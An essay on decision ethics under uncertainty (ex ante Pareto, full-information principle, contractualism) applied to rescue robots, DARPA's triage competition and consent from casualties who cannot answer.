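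Both arguments seem to rely on a principle Harman calls *Reflection for Desires*. It holds that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you will not be in a worse position to know or judge things then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth. Harman argues that the principle fails for preferences, since a preference can be reasonable without being for what is best. A mother can reasonably prefer a world that contains her child because she loves the child, even if she admits that waiting would have been better in many ways. Before she conceives, she does not have that reason, because there is no child for her to love.

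Harman still thinks that expecting to be glad is usually good evidence, unless the gladness would be unreasonable, rest on misleading information, or come from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. She also considers a simpler rule, suggested by the philosopher Caspar Hare, that a fact cannot justify an act if it depends on that act. This rule seems too strict for rescue. A patient can be grateful for a transfusion only because it kept her alive, but if she wanted to live all along, her gratitude reflects values she already had.

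The woman's approval of an amputation is harder to interpret. After a few years, she might have new work and friends because of it, and be unable to imagine herself having kept the leg. Her approval would be sincere and reasonable, but it would not show that she would have chosen to lose the leg.

In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) extends the problem to decisions made for other people. She retells a story about an old circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs when he was a child, so that he would walk comically. Even if the father had correctly predicted his son's approval, he would have had no right to do it. Howard concludes that future attitudes can help justify a decision only if we compare those that would result from every relevant option. This comparison would count against the father's decision, because his son might have been just as happy with his legs unbroken.

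Comparing people's attitudes will not always show which choice was better. Harman points out that people can be more intensely glad about a worse choice, because love for a child stirs more feeling than satisfaction at having been prudent. The comparison also leaves out those who died. Suppose 90% of survivors are later glad of the decision, whether the robot freed them immediately or waited. The two policies would look equally good in a survey, even though 25 more women in every 100 would have died if the robot waited.

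## What changes when many strangers are affected?

A prediction about one absent person can be good enough to act on, but many autonomous systems affect dozens or thousands of people with a single action. A rescue robot that lifts a concrete slab changes the survival chances of everyone beneath it, and a software agent that reorganises a shared drive moves the files of a whole department.

### Why presumed consent does not scale

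Suppose a robot has good reason to lift a slab, and each person underneath would agree to it with probability 0.95. If only one person is there, the robot can reasonably presume her consent. If there are 20 people and their answers are independent, the probability that all of them would agree is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. For 100 people it is about 0.006, so the robot can be almost certain that somebody would refuse. For the robot to be 95% sure that all 100 would agree, each person would have to agree with probability of about 0.9995. Even close relatives predict a patient's wishes far less reliably than that.

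People's answers are not fully independent, because those who share a religion or face the same danger tend to answer alike. If all 100 people would give the same answer, the probability that they all say yes stays at 0.95, but if the prediction is wrong, it is wrong about all of them.

Even if the robot reasonably believes that each of the 100 people under the slab would have agreed, it should expect to be wrong about five or so of them. A designer could argue that a reasonable belief about each person separately is enough, because each can waive only her own rights. But the designer could honestly claim only that each person probably would have agreed, not that all of them would have.

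The designer might instead claim that lifting the slab gave every person better prospects than any alternative. Philosophers call a judgement *ex ante* if it rests on people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, and *ex post* if it rests on how things turn out for each person. Under the *ex ante Pareto* principle, you should choose an option if it gives every person better prospects than any alternative.

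Some people would still refuse. Some of them may only dislike being moved without being asked, but for others, given what they value, lifting the slab may be a worse prospect than leaving it. If so, the designer's claim is false. The claim is most plausible when people want much the same thing, such as to survive or to keep their sight. Even then, philosophers disagree about whether it justifies the action.

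### Hare's case for doing what is expectedly best for everybody

Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, argues that we should take the action with the best expected outcome for each person affected. Several kinds of moral theory sometimes count against that action, and Hare thinks they are mistaken. Some egalitarians care about how equal people's outcomes are. Prioritarians give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. Some deontologists believe in constraints, meaning that certain acts, such as killing, can be wrong even when they would do more good.

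His argument combines two thoughts. When you deal with one person, it is fine to act in that person's expected interests. And many dealings with individuals can add up to dealing with a group.

In a hypothetical hospital, a hundred unconscious patients lie in separate rooms. Each has an 80% chance of surviving on the standard drug and a 90% chance on a new one, but the new drug will kill a few patients whom the standard drug would have saved.

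1. A nurse enters one room and gives the new drug. It affects only this patient and improves her chances, so the nurse does nothing wrong.
2. She does the same next door. What she did in the other room makes no difference to this patient's chances, so this is fine too.
3. She carries on until all 100 patients have the new drug.
4. A switch in the corridor would have delivered the same drug to the same patients at once. If the separate acts were fine, pressing the switch is fine as well.

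About 90 patients will survive instead of 80, but some of those who die would have lived on the standard drug. The nurse can tell each family that she did what was best for their relative, given what she knew, and that she never traded one patient against another.

Hare starts from the undemanding idea that a minimally decent person treats an improvement in someone's welfare as a reason to prefer it, though other reasons can outweigh this one. An earlier book of his began in a similar way, according to the review of *The Limits of Kindness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

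Few egalitarians would object to the new drug, because more patients live. Egalitarians would object to a policy that raised everyone's expected outcome but left the worst-off people worse off than necessary.

### Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's two medicines

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) describes such a case. Adam and Bill are ten years old and have perfect sight, but will soon go blind. Teresa, a stranger who wants to help, can produce only one of two medicines and will give it to both boys.

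The equal medicine leaves both boys with a considerable impairment, so that neither could recognise a friend across the street. The risky medicine leaves one boy with perfect sight and the other with a severe impairment that is only slightly better than blindness. Each boy has an even chance of getting perfect sight. Perfect sight has a value of 1, the considerable impairment 0.8 and the severe impairment 0.65.

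| | If Adam is lucky | If Bill is lucky | Expected value for each boy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal medicine | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky medicine | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 |

Ex ante Pareto favours the risky medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think Teresa should choose the equal one.

They first suppose that Teresa knows Adam would be the lucky one. She would then be choosing between 0.8 for both boys and 1 for Adam with 0.65 for Bill. They assume she would rightly choose 0.8 for both, because it matters more to help the boy who would be worse off. If she knew Bill would be lucky, she would make the same choice for Adam's sake. Since she would choose the equal medicine whatever she learned, she should choose it now.

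Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve call the rule behind this step the *principle of full information*. If you know that you would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state of the world, you should rank them that way now. They extend this to say that if full information might turn you against one option but could never turn you against the other, you should choose the other.

Teresa might defend the risky medicine by telling each boy that a guardian who cared only about him would have picked it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that this guardian would be choosing without knowing the outcome. A guardian who knew the outcome would serve the boy better, and the boys' guardians, if both knew it, would never both support the risky medicine, because one of them would know that his boy would lose. Teresa can work out that they would disagree even though she cannot consult them.

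The argument depends heavily on the assumption that 0.8 for both boys is better than 1 for one and 0.65 for the other. The lucky boy gains 0.2 from the risky medicine and the unlucky one loses 0.15, so Teresa must give each unit of loss over a third more weight than each unit of gain. Utilitarians would reject this assumption because they simply add up well-being, and 1.65 is more than 1.6. Some prioritarians would reject it too. One simple way to favour the worse off is to take the square root of each boy's score before adding, and the risky medicine still scores higher, by 1.81 to 1.79.

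Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also discuss the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 decision on routine breast cancer screening for women aged 40 to 49. The Task Force judged that for each woman the expected drawbacks, including the harms of follow-up tests, modestly outweighed the expected benefits, and it recommended against screening. But without screening, more women die early from undetected cancers.

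Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting as a woman's agent should not recommend something that is a bad bet for her. But they think public officials are also responsible for distributing health fairly. Officials might therefore have reason to spend money reducing false alarms until screening became worthwhile for each woman, even if taking that money from other services left every woman slightly worse off in expectation.

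The principle of full information does not apply in every case. If Adam were the only patient, Teresa would prefer the risky medicine on learning that he would be lucky and the equal one on learning that he would be unlucky, so she could not tell in advance which medicine full information would favour. The same is true if both boys would be lucky or unlucky together. Some philosophers also think that an unequal outcome is less unfair if the loser had an equal chance of winning. If they are right, Teresa has to count that chance as part of the outcome, which might make the risky medicine preferable.

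Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve tentatively think that Teresa would not have to defer to Adam and Bill even if they were adults who wanted the risky medicine. She rightfully controls the medicine, so she takes no decision away from them by choosing how to use it. This argument is less convincing for a rescue robot, because people have a right to decide what happens to their own bodies.

### How each side can answer the other

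A defender of Hare can split Teresa's choice into two visits. Suppose she can make either medicine for either boy, and a coin toss whose result she doesn't know has already determined which boy would do well on the risky one. On Monday she visits Adam and gives him the risky medicine, because it is the better bet for him. On Tuesday she does the same for Bill.

The principle of full information does not rule out what Teresa does on either visit. On Monday, if she knew how the coin had landed, she would have reason to choose the risky medicine in one case and the equal medicine in the other. The same is true on Tuesday, unless she would hold Bill back merely to keep him closer to Adam. Yet the two visits together produce the result that the principle forbids her to produce in a single act.

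Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve could answer that on Tuesday, Teresa remembers giving the other boy the risky medicine on Monday. If she gives it to Bill too, one boy is certain to end up at 0.65 and the other at 1, which neither visit would cause by itself. Similarly, a doctor may be free to prescribe either of two drugs but wrong to prescribe both if they are poisonous together.

But the two drugs harm the patient who takes them, whereas giving Bill the risky medicine improves his prospects and takes nothing from Adam. If Teresa refuses, Bill must accept worse prospects because of what she gave somebody else. That is hard to justify to him, so the two-visit case is a serious problem for egalitarians. It does not refute their position, because they can insist that the pattern across both boys matters in addition to each boy's prospects.

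The principle of full information also covers fewer cases than it seems to. Suppose each boy has his own coin. There is a one-in-four chance that both do well, and in that case Teresa would have preferred the risky medicine, so the principle no longer applies. With 20 children, the chance that all of them do well is only about one in a million, but the principle still doesn't apply. Many risks from machines are like this, since a large fleet may be almost, but not quite, certain to harm someone.

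An egalitarian could handle these cases by scoring every possible outcome, with extra weight for the worst off, and choosing the option with the best average score. This is a stronger commitment than the principle of full information, and it can make a rescuer too cautious. Mahtani, in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, gives an example in which Harry and Ian always share the same luck. A risky policy gives both men 9 or both men 0, with equal probability, and a safe policy gives both 4. The risky policy is better for each man in expectation (4.5 rather than 4), and it can never make them unequal. But a prioritarian who adds up square roots would choose the safe policy, because its score is 4 and the risky policy's average score is 3. If the numbers already reflect how the men feel about risk, this caution doesn't seem to help either of them.

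### Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance

Another way to judge a policy that helps some people and hurts others is to imagine choosing it without knowing which of them you will be. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both used this thought experiment, which Rawls called the *veil of ignorance*, but drew different conclusions from it.

Harsanyi thought that people behind the veil of ignorance would assume an equal chance of being anybody and choose whatever had the highest expected utility. Rawls thought they would demand equal basic rights and allow social and economic inequalities only if these benefited everyone, in particular the least advantaged. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that Harsanyi's rule treats people equally beforehand but does not protect anyone from extreme inequality afterwards. Choosing the option whose worst outcome is least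 bad protects whoever ends up worst off. The philosopher Derek Leben has built a collision rule for self-driving vehicles on Rawls's approach.

Suppose Teresa knows that the risky medicine would give Adam 1 and Bill 0.65, while the equal medicine would give each boy 0.8. Someone behind Harsanyi's veil would still choose the risky medicine, because an equal chance of being either boy is worth 0.825. But Bill never had that chance. A chooser who looked only at the worst position would pick the equal medicine, since 0.8 is more than 0.65.

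Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reject Harsanyi's veil here because they think it violates the *separateness of persons*. One person can sensibly accept a painful operation for years of good health, because she gets both the pain and the health. But Bill gets none of Adam's sight, so Adam's gain does not compensate him. *So severe and close restraint* describes a similar objection to cost-benefit analysis. Critics say that adding up costs and benefits sacrifices some people's interests for the greater benefit of others, so nobody can justify the result to everyone concerned. The philosopher Brian Barry, whom Mahtani quotes, also complained that nobody had adequately justified equating moral judgement with self-interested choice behind a veil.

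These objections are less damaging to Hare than to Harsanyi. Hare defends actions that improve the prospects of each actual person, given what the agent knows. Harsanyi's veil gives people imaginary prospects and can favour an action that everyone knows will hurt Bill.

However, a theorem by Harsanyi connects the two positions. As *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarises it, if every individual and the person choosing for society rank risky options by expected utility, then respecting unanimous preferences leads to a utilitarian evaluation. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve explain that each person's well-being must then have a fixed weight, however badly off that person is.

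Nobody can therefore consistently accept ex ante Pareto, priority for the worse off, and ranking policies by the expected value of their outcomes for society. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reject ex ante Pareto, while utilitarians reject priority for the worse off. Someone who thinks fair chances matter in themselves might reject ranking policies by expected value.

### When the losers have names

*Contractualists* hold that an action must be justifiable to each person it affects, and many of them refuse to add up different people's claims. Johann Frick extended this view to risk. Under his *ex ante contractualism*, we should satisfy the strongest individual claim, measured by what each person can expect beforehand (Rüger 2020, *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*).

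Rüger discusses one of Frick's examples, in which a million endangered children need a vaccine. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mild vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a minor heart problem, making each life worth 0.95 as much as a healthy one. A strong vaccine fully protects 990,000 children, but the other 10,000 die. If nobody knows which children will die, the strong vaccine gives each child an expected value of 0.99, so every child's claim favours it.

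Now suppose a blood test identifies the 10,000. Each of them would lose a life worth 0.95 with the strong vaccine, while each of the others would lose only 0.05 with the mild one. The strongest claims now favour the mild vaccine, although the strong one would kill as many children as before. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen reports the objection that ex ante views give moral significance to irrelevant information about people's identity.

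Frick's supporters can argue that the information is relevant. Before the test, the doctors can tell each child's parents that the strong vaccine is the best choice for that child, but afterward they cannot say this to 10,000 sets of parents.

A worse problem is that people may have good reason to welcome an appalling policy before they know who will suffer from it. Suppose a hospital picks one local resident a year by lot and performs fatal experiments on her, and the results save hundreds of lives. Before the draw, the policy gives everyone a better chance of survival.

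Frick responds by splitting a policy into stages and asking whether each stage is justifiable to each person, given what is known by then. Holding the draw may pass this test, but seizing the woman whose name comes up does not. By then everyone knows that the experiment is against her interests, and her earlier good prospects do not cancel her objection. The strong vaccine can pass if the children it will fail remain unknown, because a doctor then never injects a child knowing that the vaccine will fail that child.

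This test matters for any machine that learns more as it works. A robot might start lifting a slab when doing so improves everyone's chances, then detect that the next movement will crush one man. The earlier calculation does not justify that movement to him. The robot has to compare the options again, just as it would after learning something new about one person.

Learning who will lose is not always a reason to reconsider a decision. If two patients need one indivisible dose and a fair draw gives it to one, the other cannot demand a second draw, because helping her would only shift the same loss to the first patient. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve note that, on the view that equal chances matter for fairness, it is still true after the draw that the loser had a fair chance.

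The timing of information causes more trouble when the policy involves killing. *The best argument against deontology is about suitcases* describes three people locked in suitcases, one on a footbridge and two on the railway track below. Nobody knows who is where. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge would kill the person inside but stop a train from killing the other two. This lowers each person's risk of death from two thirds to one third, so all three would have reason to vote for the push.

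Suppose you could open the top suitcase before deciding whether to push it. Pushing would then be against the interests of whoever you saw inside, and someone who believes in constraints on killing would refuse to do it. Since they could predict this, they would have a reason to keep the suitcase shut. Kowalczyk (2022), in *People in Suitcases*, argues that views which combine constraints on harm with acting in everyone's interest run into serious problems when someone faces several decisions over time. He thinks we have to choose between commonsense constraints and a more consequentialist morality, and he favours the latter. A defender of constraints could equally conclude that you should not push the closed suitcase.

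Both conclusions avoid rewarding ignorance. If a robot is allowed to harm unidentified people but not identified ones, its makers have a reason to give it worse cameras. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve hold that if Teresa could easily find out who would lose and doesn't, she cannot use her ignorance to justify the result to the loser. The same standard seems right for manufacturers.

Rüger prefers an ex post version of contractualism, which compares the *expected strongest complaint* against each option. The strongest complaint against the strong vaccine is certain to be 0.95, because some child will die, and the strongest complaint against the mild vaccine is 0.05. On this view, the mild vaccine is the better choice whether or not anyone knows the children's names.

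*Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), a paper on where to place shared facilities, expresses a similar contrast mathematically. If *c*ᵢ is the cost to person *i*, a planner can minimise the largest expected cost, max E[*c*ᵢ], or the expected largest cost, E[max *c*ᵢ]. Suppose two people live at opposite ends of a street one kilometre long. If a planner tosses a coin to decide which end gets a clinic, each person's expected walk is half a kilometre. Putting the clinic in the middle also gives each a walk of half a kilometre, so the largest expected cost is the same. But after the coin toss one person always has to walk a full kilometre, so the expected largest cost is twice as high as with the clinic in the middle.

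The ex post approach can be far too restrictive when many people each face a tiny risk. Suppose a tablet spares ten million people a week of flu but kills one of them. Most people would probably accept that risk, yet the ex post rule would forbid the tablet, because the complaint of the person who dies is stronger than anyone's complaint about a week in bed. Suikkanen accepts that both approaches have such problems and proposes a compromise that considers both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under.

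### Prospects depend on how people are described

Even the claim that a policy is best in expectation for everyone can be ambiguous. In another of Mahtani's examples, a doctor, Penelope, has one dose of medicine and is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda. Reception tells her that a Ms Smith has arrived and a Ms Jones will be late. Penelope knows that Alice and Belinda are Ms Smith and Ms Jones, but not which is which, and she thinks both possibilities are equally likely.

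A full dose is worth 10 to either patient, half a dose 4, and no dose 0. If Penelope gives the full dose to whoever arrives first, Alice and Belinda each have an expected value of 5. If she splits it, each gets 4, so first come, first served looks better for both. But if she uses the same evidence and refers to the same two patients as Ms Smith and Ms Jones, first come, first served gives Ms Smith 10 and Ms Jones 0, which is worse for Ms Jones than splitting the dose.

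Mahtani considers two ways to repair ex ante Pareto. The looser one counts a policy as better for everyone if there is at least one way of describing the people on which all of them have better prospects. This turns the principle into a form of utilitarianism. Suppose a policy would give six people 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Penelope could number them, roll a die without seeing the result, and think of them as "the person whose number came up", "the next person on the list" and so on. Under each description, the expected amount is 2, the average. A policy with a higher total then always looks better for everyone, much as it would from behind Harsanyi's veil, except that these descriptions pick out real people.

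On the stricter reading, which Mahtani prefers, the policy must be better under every way of describing the people. This keeps the focus on individuals, but it rarely applies in realistic cases with some uncertainty unless everyone is in the same position. In one of her examples, a risk would raise Martha's expected well-being from 4 to 4.5 and leave Neil at 15 whatever happens. Taking the risk still fails the strict test, because Penelope could use a gerrymandered description that combines Martha's bad luck with Neil's good fortune. Hare can still say that taking the risk is fine because it is good for Martha, but he would need a reason to prefer the name "Martha" to the gerrymandered description.

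Companies can exploit this ambiguity without saying anything false. A firm that cannot predict which resident its delivery robots will hit might claim that they improve the prospects of everyone on the electoral roll. If it listed the same people by how slowly they cross the road, the slowest might have worse prospects than before. Mahtani argues that choosing one set of descriptions is a moral choice. Designers should therefore repeat the calculation with descriptions that pick out the people most likely to lose. The same question arises when a rescue robot frees whoever it reaches first, and it is part of the problem of triage.

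### When everyone agrees for opposite reasons

A city could try to avoid these problems by asking a sample of residents what they think. But Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that even if all of them support a policy, their agreement does not settle whether the city should adopt it if they have conflicting reasons.

Mongin's example is a proposed bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. One group in the poor country expects the bridge to bring in a great many foreign goods and ideas, and hopes these will end a way of life it considers backward. Another group loves that way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little extra trade. Everyone wants the bridge, but he thinks their agreement gives an international funder no reason to build it.

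Such agreement is fragile. Suppose everyone values having no bridge at 0.5. The modernisers value a flood of foreign influence at 1 and a little trade at 0.55, and give the flood a probability of 0.8, so the bridge is worth 0.91 to them. The traditionalists value the flood at 0 and a little trade at 0.7, and give the flood a probability of 0.2, so the bridge is worth 0.56 to them. Both groups therefore support the bridge. But if they learned that the true probability of a flood was 0.5, the bridge's value to the traditionalists would fall to 0.35 and they would oppose it.

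Spurious unanimity arises when people support the same option but hold incompatible beliefs, so at least some of them must be mistaken about what they are supporting. In Teresa's case, by contrast, everyone can agree about the probabilities, and the only unknown is who will be lucky. Mongin argues that spurious unanimity can arise even without uncertainty, if one group welcomes an effect that the other merely tolerates.

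Mongin shows that unanimous support can mislead even if we count it only when people agree about both the probabilities and the values. In one example, two people each draw a ball from an urn of many black balls and a few white ones, see only their own ball, and put it back. An observer asks both whether the total number of white balls drawn is likely to be even. Only someone who drew a white ball says no, because she expects the other person's ball to be black. If both say no, the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the total is two and the observer should reject the judgement they share.

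Residents may similarly each know of a different incident with a robot, such as a near miss on their own street. Each might dismiss the incident as a fluke and support the programme, while anyone who heard all the reports would see a dangerous pattern. A city that consults its residents should therefore ask them why they support or oppose the robots, share what it learns with all of them, and then ask again whether they support the programme.

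## What should a rescue robot do with casualties who cannot answer?

Rescue robots first worked at a disaster site in 2001, in the ruins of the World Trade Center. Teams have since sent them to collapsed buildings, flooded coasts and damaged mines, mainly to inspect places that people cannot enter safely or quickly. The robots map interiors, place sensors and sometimes clear rubble. Human operators have steered most of them.

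The newest robots also approach the casualties they find, film them, estimate their injuries and tell medics whom to treat first. Some can hold a conversation, so a casualty who is awake can object.

### What the robots can do

The most advanced work comes from the Triage Challenge, a three-year competition held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Triage* means sorting casualties by urgency when there are too few medics to treat everyone at once. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) sets out a two-stage plan. First, drones and ground robots identify the people who most urgently need a medic's hands-on examination. Once medics have treated the worst cases, they place sensors on the remaining casualties, and software predicts who will need life-saving treatment.

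The robots have to assess people without touching them. *A Robotic Disaster Response System for Autonomous Inspection, Respiration Rate Estimation* (Mishra, 2025) describes how the Carnegie Mellon team measured breathing from ordinary video. The software tracks the direction each point in the image moves and finds each point's main rhythm. It discards unreliable points and takes the most common rhythm among the rest. If most points on a woman's chest move back and forth 0.3 times a second, she is breathing about 18 times a minute.

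To detect amputations, the software locates a casualty's joints in pictures from several angles, builds a three-dimensional skeleton and looks for limbs of unequal length. Working from a single picture, a standard program mistook an amputated leg for a bent one. The software can still make mistakes with several pictures. In one run, the robot had no good view of a casualty's right side, and the software wrongly reported that the right arm was missing.

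Robots that can move and treat casualties are still mostly an ambition. Peck (2026) reports in *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties* that DARPA asked companies in May 2026 for small robots that could drag a wounded soldier ten metres, inject drugs, or link together into a tourniquet, a tight band that stops the blood flow to a limb. DARPA's *Surgical* competition offers $3.5 million in prizes for robots that could assist surgeons and eventually operate alone.

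Robotic transport of casualties is closer to practical use. In November 2026 the US Army tested six companies' ground vehicles in Hawaii for carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded, according to MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements*. Such vehicles are appealing because moving one casualty on foot can take four soldiers, but evaluators found that some could not handle the terrain or were too top-heavy to stay stable.

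### The 2026 final

Teams in the Triage Challenge practised on actors and manikins with simulated injuries. At the 2025 event, they searched the scenes of a mock plane crash and a mock night ambush, and robots worked with medics for the first time (DARPA, 2025).

DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* describes the final, held in Texas in November 2026. In the first part, robots had 15 minutes to find casualties and, in a separate test, five minutes to identify the severely injured. Other tests covered types of injury, alertness, evacuation priority, and heart and breathing rates. In the second part, robots and medics worked together. Half of the score depended on how quickly and accurately the robots found and classified casualties, 30% on evacuation decisions, and 20% on how many severely injured people the medics treated in time.

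None of these measures concerns a casualty who objects. A robot that backed away from someone who told it to leave would earn no points for doing so, and might lose some for an incomplete assessment. This scoring is understandable in a contest where actors play the casualties, but the winning designs will influence the robots that rescuers eventually buy.

The University of Maryland's team, RoboScout, won the $1.5 million first prize in DARPA's triage competition. Its drones and four-legged robots carry colour and thermal cameras, radar and microphones, and medics see the results as coloured pins on a map (Herschbach, 2026, *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage*). According to UA.News' summary of an Ars Technica report, *Команда из Мэриленда выиграла $1,5 млн в конкурсе DARPA* (2026), RoboScout and its medics found every casualty, while medics working without robots found about half.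 The team also identified three people who had seemed stable but were getting worse from internal bleeding.

This is strong evidence that robots can help medics find people, but weaker evidence that they can work unsupervised, because the team steered its robots by hand for nearly 40% of each run. The rules gave bonus points to robots that ran autonomously at least 60% of the time, so the team may have used about as much manual control as the bonus allowed. Jeremy Pamplin, who manages the programme, said the teams' models still needed checking against data from real trauma patients.

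### What the ethics research leaves out

Harbers, de Greeff and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Ethical Landscape of Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue*, held workshops with rescue workers to find out which values mattered to them and where those values conflicted. Privacy was one concern, because robots collect a lot of information about victims. The researchers concluded that the benefits of collecting this information largely outweigh the harms, provided that it stays within rescue organisations and is used only for the rescue. They also warned that a robot's sudden appearance could shock someone who is hurt, trapped and alone.

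Little other research exists. Researchers who later searched five databases for work on the ethics of rescue robots started with 429 results and ended with six papers that met their criteria, including one by Harbers and colleagues. The researchers grouped the papers' concerns under seven headings: fairness, false expectations, the replacement of workers, privacy, responsibility, safety and trust. Fairness came up most often, in four of the six papers. Consent was not among the headings. *Robotics and autonomous systems in public realm*, a more recent review of robots in emergency response, lists much the same concerns and also omits consent.

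The omission may reflect an assumption that emergencies suspend the need for consent. That assumption is roughly right for an unconscious casualty who needs urgent help, subject to the legal conditions on emergency treatment, but wrong for one who is awake and can tell a robot to go away. The workshops were also poorly suited to finding this problem, because the participants were rescuers and nobody spoke as a casualty.

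### Approaching and filming

A robot should normally approach anyone who may be hurt, say what it is, and look for injuries. It cannot learn whether they need help or object without going near them. The intrusion is small and ends when the robot leaves.

Tucker (2026), in *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous*, describes a staged highway pileup in which a RoboScout robot told a bloodied victim that it was there to help, asked him to move his arms, and took pictures. Designers should have the robot also tell the casualty that medics will see the pictures. This takes two seconds and lets him know specifically what he can refuse.

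If a casualty tells the robot to leave, pushes it away or covers his face, it should stop filming, back off, and pass on his location and what he said. If he seems badly hurt, a medic needs to hear about the refusal immediately, because somebody has to judge whether he understands his situation. The report is less urgent if he has only a minor injury, such as a grazed knee. A casualty who doesn't respond may be unconscious, deafened by an explosion or unable to speak the language, so the robot should keep looking at him but should not record that he agreed.

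Filming casualties without their consent is justified only for the rescue itself. In the competition, teams had to follow an ethics board's protocol when collecting data from people, and DARPA made them agree not to identify anyone in its datasets, which might accidentally include faces. Real casualties deserve at least as much protection. A company that wants to train its software on pictures of them is doing research, and should either ask for their consent once they recover or meet the separate conditions for research without consent. This issue is pressing because, as Pamplin points out, the robots cannot become reliable without data from real patients.

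### Touching and moving

The default should be stricter once a robot can touch people. It should leave a casualty where she is until a medic approves moving her, unless a danger such as fire or rising water will probably kill her first. Even then it should do only what is needed to get her out of danger. An unconscious man may have a spinal injury that the robot cannot see, so dragging him ten metres is easy to defend if it gets him away from a burning car, but not if it only puts him in a more convenient spot.

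A tourniquet is a promising first treatment for a robot to give. It can stop a fatal haemorrhage within minutes, and a medic can remove it soon afterwards, so the patient can usually still make the larger decisions. But a robot that made the same mistake as Mishra's software might clamp a healthy arm. So before tightening anything, the robot should get a second view of the limb and see signs of heavy bleeding, and a medic should check the picture. The medic's check takes a few seconds if the connection works. It is harder to say what the robot should do without one.

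If the casualty says no or pulls the limb away before the robot starts applying a tourniquet, the robot should not proceed and should call a medic. Resistance is harder to interpret once the band is tightening, because tourniquets hurt and many people will flinch. The robot should probably hold the band where it is and ask a medic to speak to the casualty. If she says she wants it off and seems to understand what that means, it should come off.

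No robot in the Triage Challenge is close to being able to amputate the trapped woman's leg. If robots ever can, a surgeon should still decide whether to amputate, using the robot's pictures and whatever anyone knows about her wishes.

### Sorting many casualties by urgency

Rescuers sort casualties by fixed rules. One widely used system is START, short for "simple triage and rapid treatment". In its standard form for adults, a medic goes through these steps:

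1. Anyone who can walk moves to a separate area and waits (green).
2. If someone is not breathing, the medic opens the airway. If breathing starts, the person needs immediate care (red). If not, the medic marks the person as dead or beyond help (black).
3. Anyone breathing more than 30 times a minute is red.
4. Anyone without a pulse at the wrist is red.
5. Anyone who cannot follow a simple command is red, and everyone else can wait a little (yellow).

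Under this rule, a casualty who cannot answer gets a higher priority. The trapped woman would be rated red on the last step alone, even if she were breathing normally. A deaf person might be rated too high, which would waste some of a medic's time.

The second step is a serious problem for a robot that only looks. Some people who appear dead start breathing when a medic tilts their head back, which a robot working at a distance cannot do. The RoboScout system that Tucker watched used black pins to mark the dead. A medic who trusts such a pin may walk past someone she could have saved. It would be safer for the robot to report that it detects no breathing, and for a person to check before anyone treats the casualty as dead.

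Nobody asks casualties whether they accept their place in the queue. Most would like to be first, so a system that needed everyone's agreement would never produce an order of treatment. Triage replaces individual consent with a public rule for everyone, which its supporters defend by pointing to the number of lives it saves. A casualty still has the right to refuse treatment and can give up her own place, but her refusal should not stop rescuers from sorting everyone else. If she refuses to be examined, the robot should give a medic the information it already has and let the medic assign her category.

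People who might one day depend on the robot have to raise objections to the rule itself before a rescue begins. Residents can object that it disadvantages their neighbourhood, disabled people can object that it makes the robot misread their bodies, and medics can object that it sends them to the wrong patients. In one of the six papers on rescue robots, Brandão and colleagues imagined a drone that delivers medicine from a base in a city centre full of students. The drone finds many people quickly, but most are young and likely to survive anyway, while older people further out wait longer. An older resident could reasonably object to that route, even if it maximises the number of people the drone finds.

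People can only object to a rule they can examine. Anyone can read START in a minute, but RoboScout uses what its leader calls an "inference engine", which combines live observations with historical data. Most residents would learn very little from its code. A city that buys such a system should instead publish how often it rates people as less urgent than they are, with separate figures for groups that it might serve badly. Skin colour is an obvious factor to test, because RoboScout's robots estimate heart rate from slight colour changes in the face. Families should also be able to find out how the system classified a relative who died, and whether a medic checked that classification.

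DARPA has another programme, In the Moment, for decisions on which experienced people disagree and no answer is clearly correct. It began in 2022 and uses triage as a main example. It aims to measure how closely an algorithm's choices match those of trusted human decision-makers, on the theory that people will more readily delegate to a system that decides as they would. The measurements could help a medic choose between two machines, or know when a machine is likely to decide differently than she would.

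But a close match would show only that the machine decides as particular medics do. If one medic favours children and another ignores age, a machine could match either perfectly, and a casualty's chances would depend on which medic the arriving machine matched. Matching a medic also does not show whether casualties would accept that medic's values. The choice between such values belongs in the public rule, and the alignment test can then check whether the machine follows that rule as a good medic would.

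### Leaving one casualty for another

A rescue robot often has to leave someone it has found. Suppose, with invented figures, that freeing the trapped woman takes half an hour and raises her chance of living by 25 percentage points compared with leaving her for the surgeon. In that time, the robot could instead reach three of the eleven other people in the building and raise each one's chance by 20 points. Leaving would save 0.6 lives on average, compared with 0.25 for staying.

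Under triage, the robot would go to the other three. Under Frick's ex ante contractualism, it would stay with the woman, because her claim to 25 percentage points is stronger than any other person's claim to 20. The case for triage seems stronger before residents know which of the twelve they will be, because a resident equally likely to be any of them would gain an average of five percentage points from a rule that sends the robot away, and about two from one that keeps it with the woman. That argument weakens if some residents know beforehand that they will usually be the ones left behind, perhaps because they live in the basement.

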